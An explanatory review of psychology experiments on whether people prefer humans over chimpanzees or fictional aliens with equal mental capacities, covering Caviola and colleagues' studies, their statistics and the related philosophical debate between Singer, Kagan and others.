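# Human preference for humans over nonhuman beings with equal mental capacities

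## The question the experiments ask

Most people believe that humans should come before other animals when both need help. If a rescuer can carry only one survivor out of a burning building, a person or a cat, nearly everyone expects them to save the person. Caviola, Schubert and colleagues (2022) write in *Humans first* that most of us would find the opposite choice unintelligible. Over the past decade, psychologists have tried to find out why people have this preference. They mainly ask people to imagine choosing between a human and a chimpanzee, an alien or a machine with the same mental capacities. If people still favour the human, something other than a difference in those capacities must explain the preference.

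Someone who saves a person instead of a cat from a burning building could be acting on the difference in species or the difference in mental capacities. Unlike the cat, the person can talk, plan for next year, judge right from wrong and feel guilt, and the two differ in nearly every other capacity that anyone has thought morally important. Almost every real pair of a human and an animal differs in both species and capacities, so such choices can't show which difference matters to the rescuer.

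*Speciesism in everyday language* (Leach, Kitchin and colleagues, 2022) reviews studies in which people gave more to causes that help humans than to causes that help animals, and preferred self-driving cars that swerve to save a human even if a dog or cat dies. In the paper's own analysis of billions of words of English from conversation, films, books and the internet, words for humans were more closely associated with words of concern and value than words for many animals were. These findings show that a preference for humans is common, but not how much of it is due to species and how much to mental capacity.

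### Moral status and speciesism

Moral status is how much a being's interests or claims count, for its own sake, in deciding what to do. Kant argued that people should avoid cruelty to animals because it could lead them to mistreat other humans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* explains that such a reason does not amount to moral status for the animal, because people would be treating it well for other humans' sake. Some philosophers hold that moral status comes in degrees and that ordinary adult humans have the highest, called full moral status.

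Moral anthropocentrism is the view that humans should have moral priority over other beings. It leaves open why they should have it.

Speciesism is a claim about why people prefer humans. The psychologist Richard Ryder coined the word in the 1970s, and the philosopher Peter Singer made it famous. Singer defines it, in a passage quoted in *Science and Speciesism*, as "a prejudice or attitude of bias" in favour of the interests of one's own species and against those of others. Fjellstrom, who traces the term's history, notes that Singer was concerned with attitudes and Ryder with behaviour. Singer also uses the word as a moral criticism. He calls speciesism "ethically indefensible" and argues that all sentient beings, meaning those that can have experiences that feel good or bad, should have their interests considered equally.

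Psychologists mostly use "speciesism" to describe how people assign moral worth, without judging whether they are wrong to do so. Caviola, Everett and Faber (2018), in *The Moral Standing of Animals*, distinguish a normative sense, in which people should not assign moral worth by species, from a descriptive sense, in which they do. In the descriptive sense, speciesism is giving a being more or less moral weight because of its species alone. This sense is wider than Singer's definition because it also covers preferences between animal species, such as dogs over pigs.

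A person can choose to save the human without giving the human a higher moral status. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two reasons why. First, parents have a special duty not to kill their own child, but this doesn't imply that their child has a higher status than a stranger's. Second, some philosophers, including Singer, think that death is a much greater loss for an ordinary adult human than for most animals, which would be a good reason to save the human over a rabbit even if both had the same status. Matching the mental capacities of the two beings largely removes the second reason, because a nonhuman that plans and hopes as a human does would seem to lose about as much by dying. The first reason still applies, since human rescuers might feel a special duty to their own species, much as parents have one to their children.

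### Three reasons for saving the human

Caviola and colleagues distinguish three reasons people might have for putting humans first. Considering an ape as clever as a person helps to tell these reasons apart.

According to the individual mental capacity principle, a being's moral status depends on its own mental capacities. Kant's view, which ties full status to the ability to set one's own ends by reasoning, is the best-known example. People who favour humans for this reason should value a person and an equally intelligent ape equally. They should also save an intelligent chimpanzee before a human with a very severe cognitive disability, which conflicts with what most people believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* identifies accounts based on individual attributes as the main source of the claim that some human beings lack full moral status.

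The species-typical mental capacity principle avoids this result by making a being's status depend on the capacities typical of its species. A severely impaired human then has the same status as other humans, and an exceptional ape has only the status of an ape. Carl Cohen, John Finnis and T. M. Scanlon have all defended versions of this principle. Someone who reasons this way will save the person rather than the exceptional ape, because apes typically lack that ape's mental capacities.

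The remaining possible explanation is that people favour the person simply because the person is human. If so, the intelligence of the ape and its relatives should make no difference.

So experimenters can use a clever ape to test whether individual capacity alone explains the preference, but not to separate the other two explanations, which both predict that people will favor the person over the ape. To separate those, they need a species whose ordinary members are as clever as humans. No such species is known, so they have to invent one.

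| Who comes first? | Individual capacity | Species-typical capacity | Species membership alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person, or an equally clever ape from an ordinary ape species | Neither | The person | The person |
| A person, or an equally clever alien whose whole species is that clever | Neither | Neither | The person |
| A severely impaired human, or an ape with greater capacities | The ape | The human | The human |

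The table treats each reason separately, but people may well hold more than one. Someone who cares about both capacity and species would still save the person over the clever ape, but with less conviction than if the ape were ordinary. An experiment therefore has to measure the strength of the preference as well as its direction.

### Measuring beliefs and controlling for them

Caviola, Everett and Faber instead used mostly real kinds of animals and humans, asked people what they believed about the minds of each, and then tried to remove the influence of those beliefs statistically.

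For this they needed a measure of speciesist attitudes, so they built the Speciesism Scale, which has six statements that people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). One reads "Morally, animals always count for less than humans." Another, that chimpanzees should have basic legal rights, is scored in reverse. When choosing the statements, they gave low priority to claims such as that a pig can suffer less than a human baby, since a person might agree because of a belief about biology. Scores were stable over time, correlating at .88 among 333 people who filled in the scale twice, four weeks apart.

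They then asked 140 Americans to divide 100 points between two charities, and donated $100 of research money in proportion to the answers. Either charity could spare one individual a day of pain and suffering for $10. On average, participants gave 68 points to a charity for humans and 32 to one for animals. They gave 72 to a charity for severely mentally disabled humans and 28 to one for chimpanzees. The same people also rated each kind of being from 0 to 100 for intelligence and for its capacity to feel pain and fear. The experimenters presented this task as a biology quiz to encourage accuracy.

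Participants rated humans as far more intelligent than animals (88 against 40), which could by itself explain the first split. Perceived intelligence cannot explain the second, because participants gave the disabled humans most of the points even though they rated chimpanzees as more intelligent (67 against 54) and about equally capable of suffering (92 against 90). This result is hard to reconcile with the individual mental capacity principle, but it fits the species-typical principle because the disabled humans belong to a species that typically has advanced capacities.

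Caviola, Everett and Faber used regression to predict each person's allocation from several measurements at once and to see how much each group of measurements added to the prediction. They entered demographic data first, then measures of personality and prejudice, then the beliefs about intelligence and suffering, and last the Speciesism Scale. In the choice between humans and animals, the beliefs explained a further 11% of the variation between people, and the scale another 17%. In the choice between disabled humans and chimpanzees, the figures were 17% and 7%. They concluded that beliefs about animal minds explain part of the difference in treatment and speciesism explains part of the rest.

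There are several problems with inferring a preference based on species alone from that regression. One is that ratings are noisy. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate this problem with simulated data for 120 summer days, on which heat increases both ice-cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. Sales and deaths correlate at .49. Controlling for the recorded temperature correctly removes the correlation (−.02), but controlling for people's ratings of how hot the day felt leaves a correlation of .33, which wrongly suggests that ice-cream sales and drowning are linked independently of heat. This false link appeared in 92% of 10,000 simulation runs. Larger samples make the problem worse because they make the false link easier to detect.

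A person's rating of a chimpanzee's intelligence also imperfectly measures what the person really thinks about chimpanzees. Controlling for the rating leaves some of the real belief uncontrolled, and the Speciesism Scale can pick up the remainder. The 17% and the 7% are therefore poor guides to how much species matters by itself. The donation result may still be right, and the comparison between disabled humans and chimpanzees does not depend on the regression.

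Statistical control can also err in the other direction. People with higher Speciesism scores rated chimpanzees as less intelligent and less able to suffer. Low opinions of animal minds may lead people to value animals less, or people who already value animals less may play down animals' mental abilities to justify it, as research on meat-eating suggests they do with animals they think of as food. In the second case, removing the influence of beliefs also removes some of the speciesism. Caviola, Everett and Faber acknowledge that they cannot tell from their data which way the influence runs.

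Another difficulty with the scale is that someone might agree that animals always count for less than humans because they think animals have simpler minds. A high score therefore shows that a person ranks humans above animals, but it is weaker evidence of why.

A matched-capacity dilemma gets around most of this. It is a forced or graded choice between a human and a nonhuman in which the experimenter states that both have the same mental capacities. Nobody has to measure beliefs and subtract them afterwards, because the scenario fixes the capacities before anyone chooses. The preference for the human that remains is the species-membership effect. (If the scenario also makes the two species alike in their typical capacities, the species-typical explanation drops out as well.)

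The method depends on participants accepting what they read. Someone told about an ape with a human mind may still picture an ordinary ape. Researchers can check for this by asking participants to rate the two minds and excluding the answers of those who rate the nonhuman's mind lower, as Caviola and colleagues did in one of their studies with chimpanzees.

### The seven-point scale

Most of these studies record the choice on a scale from 1 to 7. Typically, 1 means that one should definitely help the human, and 7 means that one should definitely help the nonhuman. The midpoint, 4, means that neither has priority. Some versions describe it as both options being equally right, and others as flipping a coin.

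Researchers summarise the answers in two ways. They count the participants who put the human first (any answer below 4) and compare them with everyone else, which lumps the undecided together with those who favour the nonhuman. They also take the mean answer and test how far it lies from 4. To express that distance as an effect size they use Cohen's d, a difference between means, or between a mean and a fixed point, divided by a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely answers spread):

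d = (4 − mean) / standard deviation

When the human is at the low end of the scale, a positive d means that answers lean towards the human, and a d of zero means that they lean neither way. By a common rule of thumb, a d of 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

Suppose that 100 people answer, and 50 choose 1 while the other 50 choose 4. The mean is 2.5 and the standard deviation is about 1.5, so d = (4 − 2.5) / 1.5 = 1.0, which is a large effect. The t-value, which here is d multiplied by the square root of the number of participants, is 10, far larger than chance would plausibly produce. Yet half of these people gave the human no priority, so the sample shows a large average effect in favor of the human but no majority for the human.

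The size of d also depends on how much people agree. If everyone leaned only slightly towards the human, answers would vary little and d could be higher than in this example, even though nobody felt strongly. A large d is therefore evidence of a consistent lean in the group, but readers need the mean and the proportions to learn how many people lean that way and how strongly.

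## Humans against chimpanzees of equal mental capacity

Caviola and colleagues open *Humans first* with two experiments in which people choose between saving a human and saving a chimpanzee. In Study 1a, both have simpler minds than a typical adult human. In Study 1b, some of the chimpanzees have human or superhuman minds. The researchers preregistered both studies and predicted that participants would still favour the human.

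The participants were Americans who do short paid tasks on the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk. The final samples were 250 people in Study 1a and 253 in Study 1b. Neither was a random sample of Americans, so the percentages are more reliable for comparing answers between dilemmas than for estimating how common each view is in the country.

### Telling participants that the minds are equal

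Participants in Study 1a first read a short text about real research in which some chimpanzees turned out to have far greater mental capacities than scientists had assumed. They also read that training might increase chimpanzees' capacities further. They then read a scenario in which scientists had brought together chimpanzees and humans with mental impairments to study how they solve puzzles. Some individuals of each species had "lower mental capacity" and some "higher mental capacity".

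The researchers gave a single description of each level that covered both species. Humans and chimpanzees at the lower level could communicate and form relationships only in a rudimentary way. They were not self-aware, could not judge right from wrong or plan ahead, acted mostly on impulse and instinct, and could not feel grief or guilt. Those at the higher level had some language and fairly complex relationships. They were somewhat self-aware, had a basic sense of right and wrong, could make autonomous decisions and simple plans, and could feel grief and guilt.

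Participants then read that a human and a chimpanzee at the same level "have the exact same mental capacities". The researchers say in the paper that they do not think this is true of any real human and chimpanzee. They used this wording because a weaker phrase such as "broadly equivalent" could have led participants to think that the humans had some further ability that mattered morally.

A participant might still have imagined two minds that were equal overall but different in detail, with the human better at moral judgement and the chimpanzee better at practical reasoning. If that participant cared most about moral judgement, that difference in capacity would explain the choice. The researchers consider this unlikely, partly because the description used the same words for both species' language, self-awareness, moral judgement, planning and emotion. The humans' impairments also left little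 room for extra abilities, especially at the lower level.

The text in Study 1a also assured participants that every individual could feel pain and suffering equally, whatever its species or level of mental capacity. Without this assurance, people might have saved the impaired human because they thought humans suffer more.

### Checking that participants accepted it

Next, participants rated the mental capacities of all four kinds of being, and their capacity to feel pain, on sliders from 0 to 100. The researchers excluded anyone who rated a chimpanzee's mental capacities 5 or more points lower than those of a human at the same capacity level. They did not exclude anyone for rating a chimpanzee higher than the human. The main analysis did not apply the exclusion rule to the pain ratings.

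This rule removed 41 of the original 296 participants and accounted for most of the 46 exclusions. About one in seven participants had just read that the two minds were exactly the same and still rated the chimpanzee's lower. Some may have skimmed the text. The researchers suggest that others may have played down the chimpanzee's mind because they already valued the animal less.

If so, excluding these people could make the preference for humans look weaker than it is. Keeping them has the opposite risk, since some may honestly have believed that the chimpanzee had the lesser mind and chosen accordingly. The researchers excluded them because they wanted to know how people value a chimpanzee whose mind they accept as equal. They also ran the analysis with nobody excluded, and again after dropping people who had rated the chimpanzee's capacity for pain 5 or more points lower. The pattern of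 results was the same each time. (Passing the check does not prove that a participant fully believed the description.)

### The medicine dilemma

Each participant then answered six dilemmas in random order. In each, two individuals had a lethal disease and there was medicine for only one of them. The disease was not contagious, so protecting other humans from infection was not a reason to treat the human first.

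In each dilemma, the researchers asked participants which individual one should save "from an ethical perspective". Participants answered on the seven-point scale, whose midpoint was labeled "It is equally ethically right to save the one or the other". Four of the dilemmas set a human against a chimpanzee, covering every combination of lower and higher mental capacity. The other two set a more capable individual against a less capable one of the same species.

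The researchers scored the answers both by the share below 4 and by the mean. The two methods mostly give the same result, but they differ in one important case in Study 1b.

### Chimpanzees with human and superhuman minds

All the minds in Study 1a were less capable than a typical adult human's. Someone who shares Kant's view of full moral status might discount a chimpanzee with "some language skills" but still value one with a fully human mind as much as a person. And if moral status keeps rising with capacity, a chimpanzee with a superhuman mind should take priority over an ordinary human.

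To test this, the researchers gave a second sample a text about real attempts to enhance human cognition, the possibility of using the same technology on some chimpanzees, and the ethical problems this might raise. In the dilemmas that followed, the humans and chimpanzees had low (animal-level), high (human-level) or extraordinary (above human-level) mental capacity.

There were fifteen dilemmas, again about a medicine that could save only one life. Three involved two humans and three involved two chimpanzees. The remaining nine set a human against a chimpanzee, and the researchers sorted them into three groups of three:

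- The human is more capable (for instance, an extraordinary human and a chimpanzee with a human-level mind).
- The two are equally capable (both low, both high or both extraordinary).
- The chimpanzee is more capable (for instance, a chimpanzee with a human-level mind and a human with an animal-level mind).

The researchers averaged each participant's three answers within a group and used these averages in all further analyses. A participant counted as putting the human first if their average was below 4, so two answers of 4 and one of 3 were enough.

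Within each group, people who strongly favoured the human in one dilemma tended to do so in the others. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely answers to related questions go together, was between 0.90 and 0.94 out of a possible 1. The average answer could still have differed between the three dilemmas, because alpha stays high if everyone's answers shift by the same amount from one dilemma to another. The average for equally capable pairs therefore cannot show whether the preference is weaker between two human-level minds than between two animal-level ones.

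Study 1a is the only study in which the researchers report telling participants that the two beings had an equal capacity for pain. In Study 1b, some participants may have assumed that one being would suffer more. Study 1a is therefore better controlled, but Study 1b covers a much wider range of minds.

### Choices at equal capacity

The table gives the results for each human–chimpanzee dilemma in Study 1a and each group of these dilemmas in Study 1b. The d values for Study 1a are calculated from the published means and standard deviations (SD), and those for Study 1b are as published.

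| Study | Who is more capable? | Human first | Equally right | Chimpanzee first | Mean (SD) | 4 − mean | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | Human | 85.6% | 13.6% | 0.8% | 1.72 (1.19) | 2.28 | 1.92 |
| 1a | Neither (both lower) | 77.2% | 20.4% | 2.4% | 2.08 (1.42) | 1.92 | 1.35 |
| 1a | Neither (both higher) | 78.0% | 18.8% | 3.2% | 2.05 (1.43) | 1.95 | 1.36 |
| 1a | Chimpanzee | 66.0% | 20.4% | 13.6% | 2.65 (1.82) | 1.35 | 0.74 |
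| 1b | Human | 85.0% | 13.4% | 1.6% | 2.01 (1.22) | 1.99 | 1.64 |
| 1b | Neither | 70.0% | 26.9% | 3.1% | 2.50 (1.41) | 1.50 | 1.07 |
| 1b | Chimpanzee | 53.3% | 17.8% | 28.9% | 3.26 (1.77) | 0.74 | 0.42 |

In Study 1a, 77.2% of participants put the human first when the human and the chimpanzee both had lower mental capacity, and 78.0% did when both had higher capacity. Only about a fifth answered 4, the answer everyone would have given if they had followed only the individual mental capacity principle. The mean answers were close to 2, one step from the strongest possible preference for the human.

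In Study 1a, the share of participants favouring the human over an equally capable chimpanzee differed by less than a percentage point between the lower and higher levels of mental capacity. At the lower level, neither could tell right from wrong, while at the higher level, both had language, guilt and some moral sense.

The preference was somewhat weaker in Study 1b, where 70.0% put the human first at equal capacity, 26.9% called the two choices equally right, and hardly anyone preferred the chimpanzee. The effect was still large (d = 1.07).

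*Rethinking the Measurement of Speciesism*, an August 2026 comment by Lancaster University psychologist Piazza, calls this research the most effective experimental study of speciesism in Singer's sense. In Piazza's view, speciesism in this sense requires the human and the animal to be morally equivalent, above all in their capacity to suffer. Study 1a meets this requirement most clearly because participants read that both beings could suffer equally.

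### When the chimpanzee is more capable

In Study 1a, 77.2% of participants prioritised the lower-capacity human over an equally limited chimpanzee, and 66.0% did so when the chimpanzee was more capable than the human. The share favouring the chimpanzee rose from 2.4% to 13.6%, while the share who called the choices equally right stayed at 20.4%. Significantly more than half of participants favoured the human even over the more capable chimpanzee (p < .001).

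Study 1b had a closer result. When the chimpanzee was more capable, 135 of the 253 participants (53.3%) put the human first, 73 (28.9%) put the chimpanzee first and 45 (17.8%) scored exactly at the midpoint. The researchers compared the 135 with the other 118 and found no significant difference (p = .29). If the true share were exactly half, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance 29% of the time. The true share could plausibly lie between about 47% and 59%.

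The researchers write in the abstract that "most participants" prioritised humans even when the animals had equal or more advanced mental capacities. This was true in both studies when capacities were equal, and in Study 1a when the chimpanzee was more capable. When the chimpanzees were more capable in Study 1b, the data do not establish a majority either way.

On average, participants leaned towards the less capable human in these dilemmas. Their mean answer of 3.26 was significantly below the midpoint (t = −6.64, p < .001, d = 0.42), and 65% of the 208 people who took a side chose the human. The test on proportions can obscure this preference because it groups undecided participants with those who favoured the chimpanzee.

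The paper's discussion of Study 1b mistakenly reports that 53.3% of participants "prioritized the chimpanzee". The results section and the table of results both give 53.3% as the share who prioritised the human, and the same sentence of the discussion gives the chimpanzee's share as 28.9%.

### Comparing the effects of species and capacity

Participants did care about capacity. In Study 1b, where answers below the midpoint of 4 favored the human, the mean answer was 2.01 when the human was more capable, 2.50 when the two were equal, and 3.26 when the chimpanzee was more capable. All three means differed significantly from one another. The average preference for the human, measured as distance from the midpoint, shrank by almost two-thirds from the first condition to the last, but it never became a preference for the chimpanzee.

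The effect size d fell even faster, from 1.64 to 1.07 to 0.42, because people also disagreed more, with the standard deviation rising from 1.22 to 1.77. Almost any moral view favours the human when the human has the better mind, but when the chimpanzee has it, people must decide whether species or mental capacity matters more.

In Study 1b, 177 participants put the human first when the human and the chimpanzee had equal mental capacities, and 135 did so when the chimpanzee's were greater. So at least a sixth of the sample (42 people) favoured the human only if the chimpanzee was not more capable. But at most 26.9% answered as the individual mental capacity principle predicts throughout, since no more than that scored at the midpoint when capacities were equal.

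A simple calculation gives a rough idea of how the two considerations compare. Suppose that the lean towards the human has a species part, which always favours the human, and a capacity part, which favours whichever being is more capable. For Study 1b:

species part + capacity part = 1.99

species part − capacity part = 0.74

Solving these gives a species part of about 1.37 points and a capacity part of about 0.63, so species counted for roughly twice as much. If the model were exactly right, the lean at equal capacity would also be 1.37, close to the actual 1.50. The same calculation for Study 1a gives about 1.82 and 0.47, so species counted for nearly four times as much.

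These ratios depend on the gaps in capacity that the researchers chose. The more capable chimpanzee in Study 1a had some language and was somewhat self-aware. In Study 1b it could have a superhuman mind while the human had the mind of an animal, and capacity had more influence. A wider gap might have reversed the preference for humans. The researchers write that changing individual capacity "could never flip the priority" from humans to animals, which is true of the averages they report. But the last row of the table averages three dilemmas, so it cannot rule out a reversal in the one with the widest gap.

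The scale also fails to capture some of the effect of capacity. Someone who answers 1 when the two minds are equal cannot show a stronger preference for the human when the human's mind is better. This probably helps explain why the lean toward the human in Study 1b grew by only 0.49 points when the human gained the advantage but fell by 0.76 points when the chimpanzee did.

### Choosing within one species

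When both individuals belong to the same species, a preference for one can't be due to species membership, so these dilemmas directly show how much capacity matters to people. In the following table, a lower mean indicates a stronger preference for the more capable individual.

| Study | Pair | More capable first | Equally right | Less capable first | Mean (SD) | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
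| 1a | Two humans | 32.4% | 67.2% | 0.4% | 3.24 (1.21) | 0.63 |
| 1a | Two chimpanzees | 48.0% | 51.2% | 0.8% | 2.89 (1.35) | 0.82 |
| 1b | Two humans | 51.4% | 47.4% | 1.2% | 3.16 (1.14) | 0.74 |
| 1b | Two chimpanzees | 61.7% | 37.1% | 1.2% | 2.80 (1.21) | 0.99 |

In Study 1a, most participants said it was equally right to save either individual, whether the pair were humans or chimpanzees. Almost all the others chose the more capable individual, and only one of the 250 participants favoured the less capable human. In Study 1b, where the gaps in capacity were larger, about half favoured the more capable human and 61.7% favoured the more capable chimpanzee.

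In both studies, mental capacity mattered more in comparisons between chimpanzees than in comparisons between humans. The difference was small (d = 0.27 in Study 1a and 0.31 in Study 1b) but statistically significant. The researchers suggest that this difference could itself be speciesist, since people would be applying a standard to animals that they partly waive for humans.

They found some support for this in participants' answers to the Speciesism Scale. In Study 1a, people with higher scores had a stronger preference for the more capable chimpanzee over the less capable one, but no stronger preference for the more capable human. They were also more likely to choose the human in every human–chimpanzee dilemma. Piazza argues, however, that the scale mostly measures something other than speciesism. Five of its six statements are about whether it is acceptable to use animals, for example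 in circuses, and only one directly compares the worth of humans and animals. The correlation may therefore show only that people who are comfortable with using animals are also more willing to rank them by ability.

The unevenness may not be stable either. *Becoming Speciesist* (Caviola, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) found no clear difference of this kind in dilemmas with monkeys, and describes the 2022 evidence for it as weak and "nonrobust". The American adults in the study preferred the more capable individual equally strongly for humans and for monkeys (d = 0.84 in both cases).

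The human–chimpanzee dilemmas in Study 1a are another reason for doubt. Raising the human from lower to higher capacity moved the mean answer towards the human by 0.36 or 0.60 points, depending on which chimpanzee was the alternative. Raising the chimpanzee instead moved the mean towards the chimpanzee by 0.33 or 0.57 points, depending on the human. So when people chose between the species, an increase in capacity mattered about as much in a human as in a chimpanzee. One possible explanation is that people are reluctant to rank two humans by mental ability when comparing them directly, but neither study tested this.

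The species-typical mental capacity principle gives two chimpanzees the same moral status however much their minds differ. People who saved the more capable of two chimpanzees must therefore have given weight to something else, most likely the individual's own capacities. But the principle could still explain why so many people preferred a human to an equally capable chimpanzee, because the clever chimpanzees in both studies were unusually capable for their species.

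## Humans against fictional species of equal capacity

The chimpanzee studies could not test the species-typical mental capacity principle, because a clever chimpanzee is exceptional for its species. In Study 2, Caviola and colleagues therefore asked participants to imagine Atlans, a made-up extraterrestrial species whose ordinary members could be as clever as humans. They chose aliens because they thought people would find a clever alien species more credible than a clever animal species. Making up the species also let them describe the typical Atlan differently to different participants.

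One group read that typical Atlans have advanced thoughts, complex language, culture and politics, as humans do, but that a few severely mentally disabled Atlans have minds comparable to a typical monkey's. Another group read that typical Atlans have basic minds, but that a few special Atlans have advanced ones. A third group read that typical monkeys have basic minds, but that a few have advanced ones.

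Both Atlan groups therefore judged an Atlan with a basic mind. For one group, it was a disabled member of a clever species, and for the other, it was an ordinary member of a species with basic minds. People who follow the species-typical principle should treat these two Atlans differently, while people who care only about an individual's own capacities should treat them the same.

### The species-typical view and personism

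Cohen, Finnis and Scanlon defended the species-typical principle in works published between 1986 and 1998. In *Our Fellow Creatures*, McMahan (2005) discusses a closely related argument, which he calls the "nature-of-the-kind argument". According to this argument, all human beings have higher psychological capacities by nature, even if some happen to lack them. McMahan rejects it and defends moral individualism, the view that a being's own characteristics should determine how others treat it.

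The philosopher Shelly Kagan argues in *What's Wrong with Speciesism?* (2016) that most people are "personists" rather than speciesists. Personists give higher moral status to persons, meaning beings that are self-conscious and at least minimally rational. In a lecture described in the Uehiro Centre's report *The Moral Significance of Animal Suffering*, Kagan argued that nobody thinks Superman matters less because he belongs to another species. A reader objected in a comment on the report that Superman looks and behaves almost exactly like a human, and that a real Superman might well face prejudice. Atlans are a harder test of Kagan's claim, because people do not already know them as a human-looking hero.

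Very severely impaired humans are not persons, so simple personism has the same trouble with them as the individual mental capacity principle does. Kagan's solution is "modal personism", which also gives extra status to beings that could have been persons. McMahan sets out the reasoning in *On 'Modal Personism'*. The characteristic members of the human species are persons, so every human has a nature that makes being a person possible. A human who never became a person because of an early accident could have been one, and Kagan suggests that this fact itself raises the human's moral status. He writes that he is "not confident" that anyone can adequately defend the view.

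Singer (2016), in *Why Speciesism is Wrong*, replies that Kagan has misconstrued his argument. He also reads Kagan as proposing that someone's interests count more if the typical adults of their species are persons. Singer accepts that this would not be speciesism, but says it is an old view, common among natural law ethicists, who derive moral rules from human nature, and that others have already criticised it at length. According to BioEdge's *Peter Singer under fire, again*, he compares it to their usual case against abortion and euthanasia for profoundly intellectually disabled humans. So Singer and Kagan agree that people who reason this way are not speciesists. Whether most people are speciesists then depends partly on how they reason, which experiments can investigate.

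The two also disagree about whether speciesism is wrong. Singer argues that it is, because we should give equal consideration to like interests. Jaquet, in *What's Wrong with Speciesism*, a later paper with the same title as Kagan's, sets out Kagan's objection as a dilemma about the word "like":

- Two interests might be alike if they matter equally to the well-being of those who have them. But suppose that an innocent prisoner and a guilty one are equally miserable. Many people think that the innocent prisoner's suffering counts for more, so they reject the principle on this reading.
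- Two interests might instead be alike if they share every morally relevant feature. The principle then leaves open whether species is such a feature, and Singer would have to assume that it isn't.

Singer defends the first reading and replies that punishing the guilty can be right because it deters crime. Jaquet thinks this reply misses the point, since the intuition is that deserved suffering matters less in itself. Jaquet still considers speciesism wrong because species membership is a merely biological property. Experiments with aliens cannot resolve this part of the dispute. Hopster (2019) points out in *The Speciesism Debate* that speciesism would not be the correct ethical view merely because most people held it.

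### How modal personism differs from the species-typical view

Like Singer, Caviola and colleagues treat Kagan's view as a species-typical one, listing his 2019 book *How to Count Animals, More or Less* among the defences of the species-typical principle. That principle and Kagan's view, modal personism, usually have the same implications, because most severely impaired humans belong to a species of persons and could have been persons themselves. They differ because the species-typical principle depends on what other members of the species are like, while modal personism depends on what could have happened to the individual.

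DeGrazia (2016), in *Modal Personhood and Moral Status*, describes two infants who lack cerebral hemispheres and can never become persons. One infant's defect arose by chance in the womb. The other's is genetic, and he could not have existed with different genes. The species-typical principle gives both infants the same status, but modal personism raises the status only of the first, who could have been a person. Kagan accepts something close to this, since his own intuition is that a human who could not have been a person has no higher status than an animal with comparable capacities. DeGrazia finds it implausible that the two infants differ in status.

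Dogs could provide the opposite case. DeGrazia argues that if genetic enhancement could one day turn a dog into a person, an ordinary dog would be a being that might have been a person, so modal personism would raise its status. The species-typical principle would not raise it, because the typical dog would be no cleverer than before. Kagan could reply that his definition covers only beings that could have been persons but no longer can be. McMahan considers this restriction arbitrary, since having the ability to become a person seems at least as important as having once had it.

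DeGrazia also questions why an unrealised possibility should matter at all. An American football team may regret missing an easy field goal more than missing a hopeless one, but it gets no points either way. Smolkin (2017), in *Kagan on Speciesism and Modal Personism*, defends what he takes to be the best version of modal personism, but objects to the kind of argument Kagan uses to show that most people are not speciesists.

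### What each view predicts about Atlans

The following table shows who has priority under each view when the two individuals in Study 2 have the same mental capacities. The priorities are the same under simple personism as under the individual mental capacity principle.

| Equally capable individuals | Individual capacity | Species-typical capacity | Modal personism | Species membership alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
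| Advanced human and advanced Atlan, typical Atlans advanced | Neither | Neither | Neither | The human |
| Advanced human and advanced Atlan, typical Atlans basic | Neither | The human | Neither | The human |
| Basic human and basic Atlan, typical Atlans advanced | Neither | Neither | Neither | The human |
| Basic human and basic Atlan, typical Atlans basic | Neither | The human | The human | The human |

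When typical Atlans are advanced, only species membership gives a reason to favour the human. Study 2 can therefore test whether individual capacity, species-typical capacity or personism is enough to explain the preference.

The study tests modal personism less directly. The last row depends on the assumption that an ordinary Atlan from a simple species could not have been a person. But participants read that a few such Atlans do have advanced minds, so some may have thought that any of them could have had one. The study also did not include cases like DeGrazia's infants, in which a human could not have been a person.

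### Humans against Atlans

The final sample of Study 2 was 559 Americans recruited from the same online marketplace as before. Of these, 187 read about typically advanced Atlans, 181 about typically basic Atlans and 191 about monkeys. The researchers preregistered the prediction that people would put humans first whatever was typical of the other species.

Participants read that people sometimes have to choose whose life to save, whose illness to treat or whose pain to relieve. They then chose which of two individuals to help, using the usual seven-point scale, on which the midpoint meant a coin flip. Four dilemmas paired a human with a nonhuman.

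| | Typically advanced Atlans | Typically basic Atlans | Monkeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic human, basic nonhuman: mean (SD) | 3.02 (1.39) | 2.77 (1.50) | 1.86 (1.40) |
| Advanced human, advanced nonhuman: mean (SD) | 3.09 (1.48) | 2.94 (1.61) | 2.06 (1.46) |
| Advanced human, basic nonhuman: mean (SD) | 2.73 (1.83) | 2.43 (1.67) | 1.81 (1.48) |
| Basic human, advanced nonhuman: mean (SD) | 4.03 (2.04) | 3.88 (1.93) | 2.80 (1.97) |
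| Human first, average of the four dilemmas | 55.1% | 60.2% | 85.3% |
| Coin flip, average of the four dilemmas | 36.4% | 32.0% | 8.4% |
| Nonhuman first, average of the four dilemmas | 8.6% | 7.7% | 6.3% |

The researchers based the percentages on each person's average answer to all four dilemmas, counting an average below 4 as putting the human first. Only two of the four dilemmas match the individuals' capacities, so the 55.1% is not the share of people who favoured a human over an equally capable Atlan. Someone who cared only about individual capacity might answer 4 to both matched dilemmas, 1 when the human was more capable and 6 when the Atlan was. That person's average would be 3.75, which counts as putting the human first.

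The two matched dilemmas are more informative. With typically advanced Atlans, the mean was 3.02 when both individuals had basic minds and 3.09 when both had advanced ones, so participants leaned towards the human by about one point. Dividing by the standard deviations gives a d of about 0.7 and 0.6, a medium to large effect. Neither kind of mental capacity predicts this lean, and neither does personism. The lean is evidence against Kagan's claim about what most people believe, particularly in the dilemma between two advanced individuals, who are both plainly persons.

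But the study does not show that most people favoured the human over typically advanced Atlans. The 55.1% was not significantly more than half (p = .16), and more than a third of participants averaged exactly 4. Personism may well describe many of them. Some who chose the human may have thought that the Atlan had the same moral status but that humans should help their own kind first. The researchers later tested this by asking whom an alien rescuer should save.

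The typical capacity of the species made little difference to how strongly people favoured the human. The preference persisted among people who read that typical Atlans were advanced, though it should have disappeared if typical capacity were the whole explanation. When both individuals were basic, the preference was 1.23 points among people who read that typical Atlans were basic and 0.98 among those who read that they were advanced. When both individuals were advanced, it was 1.06 and 0.91 points respectively. None of the differences between these two groups of people was statistically significant, in these dilemmas or the others.

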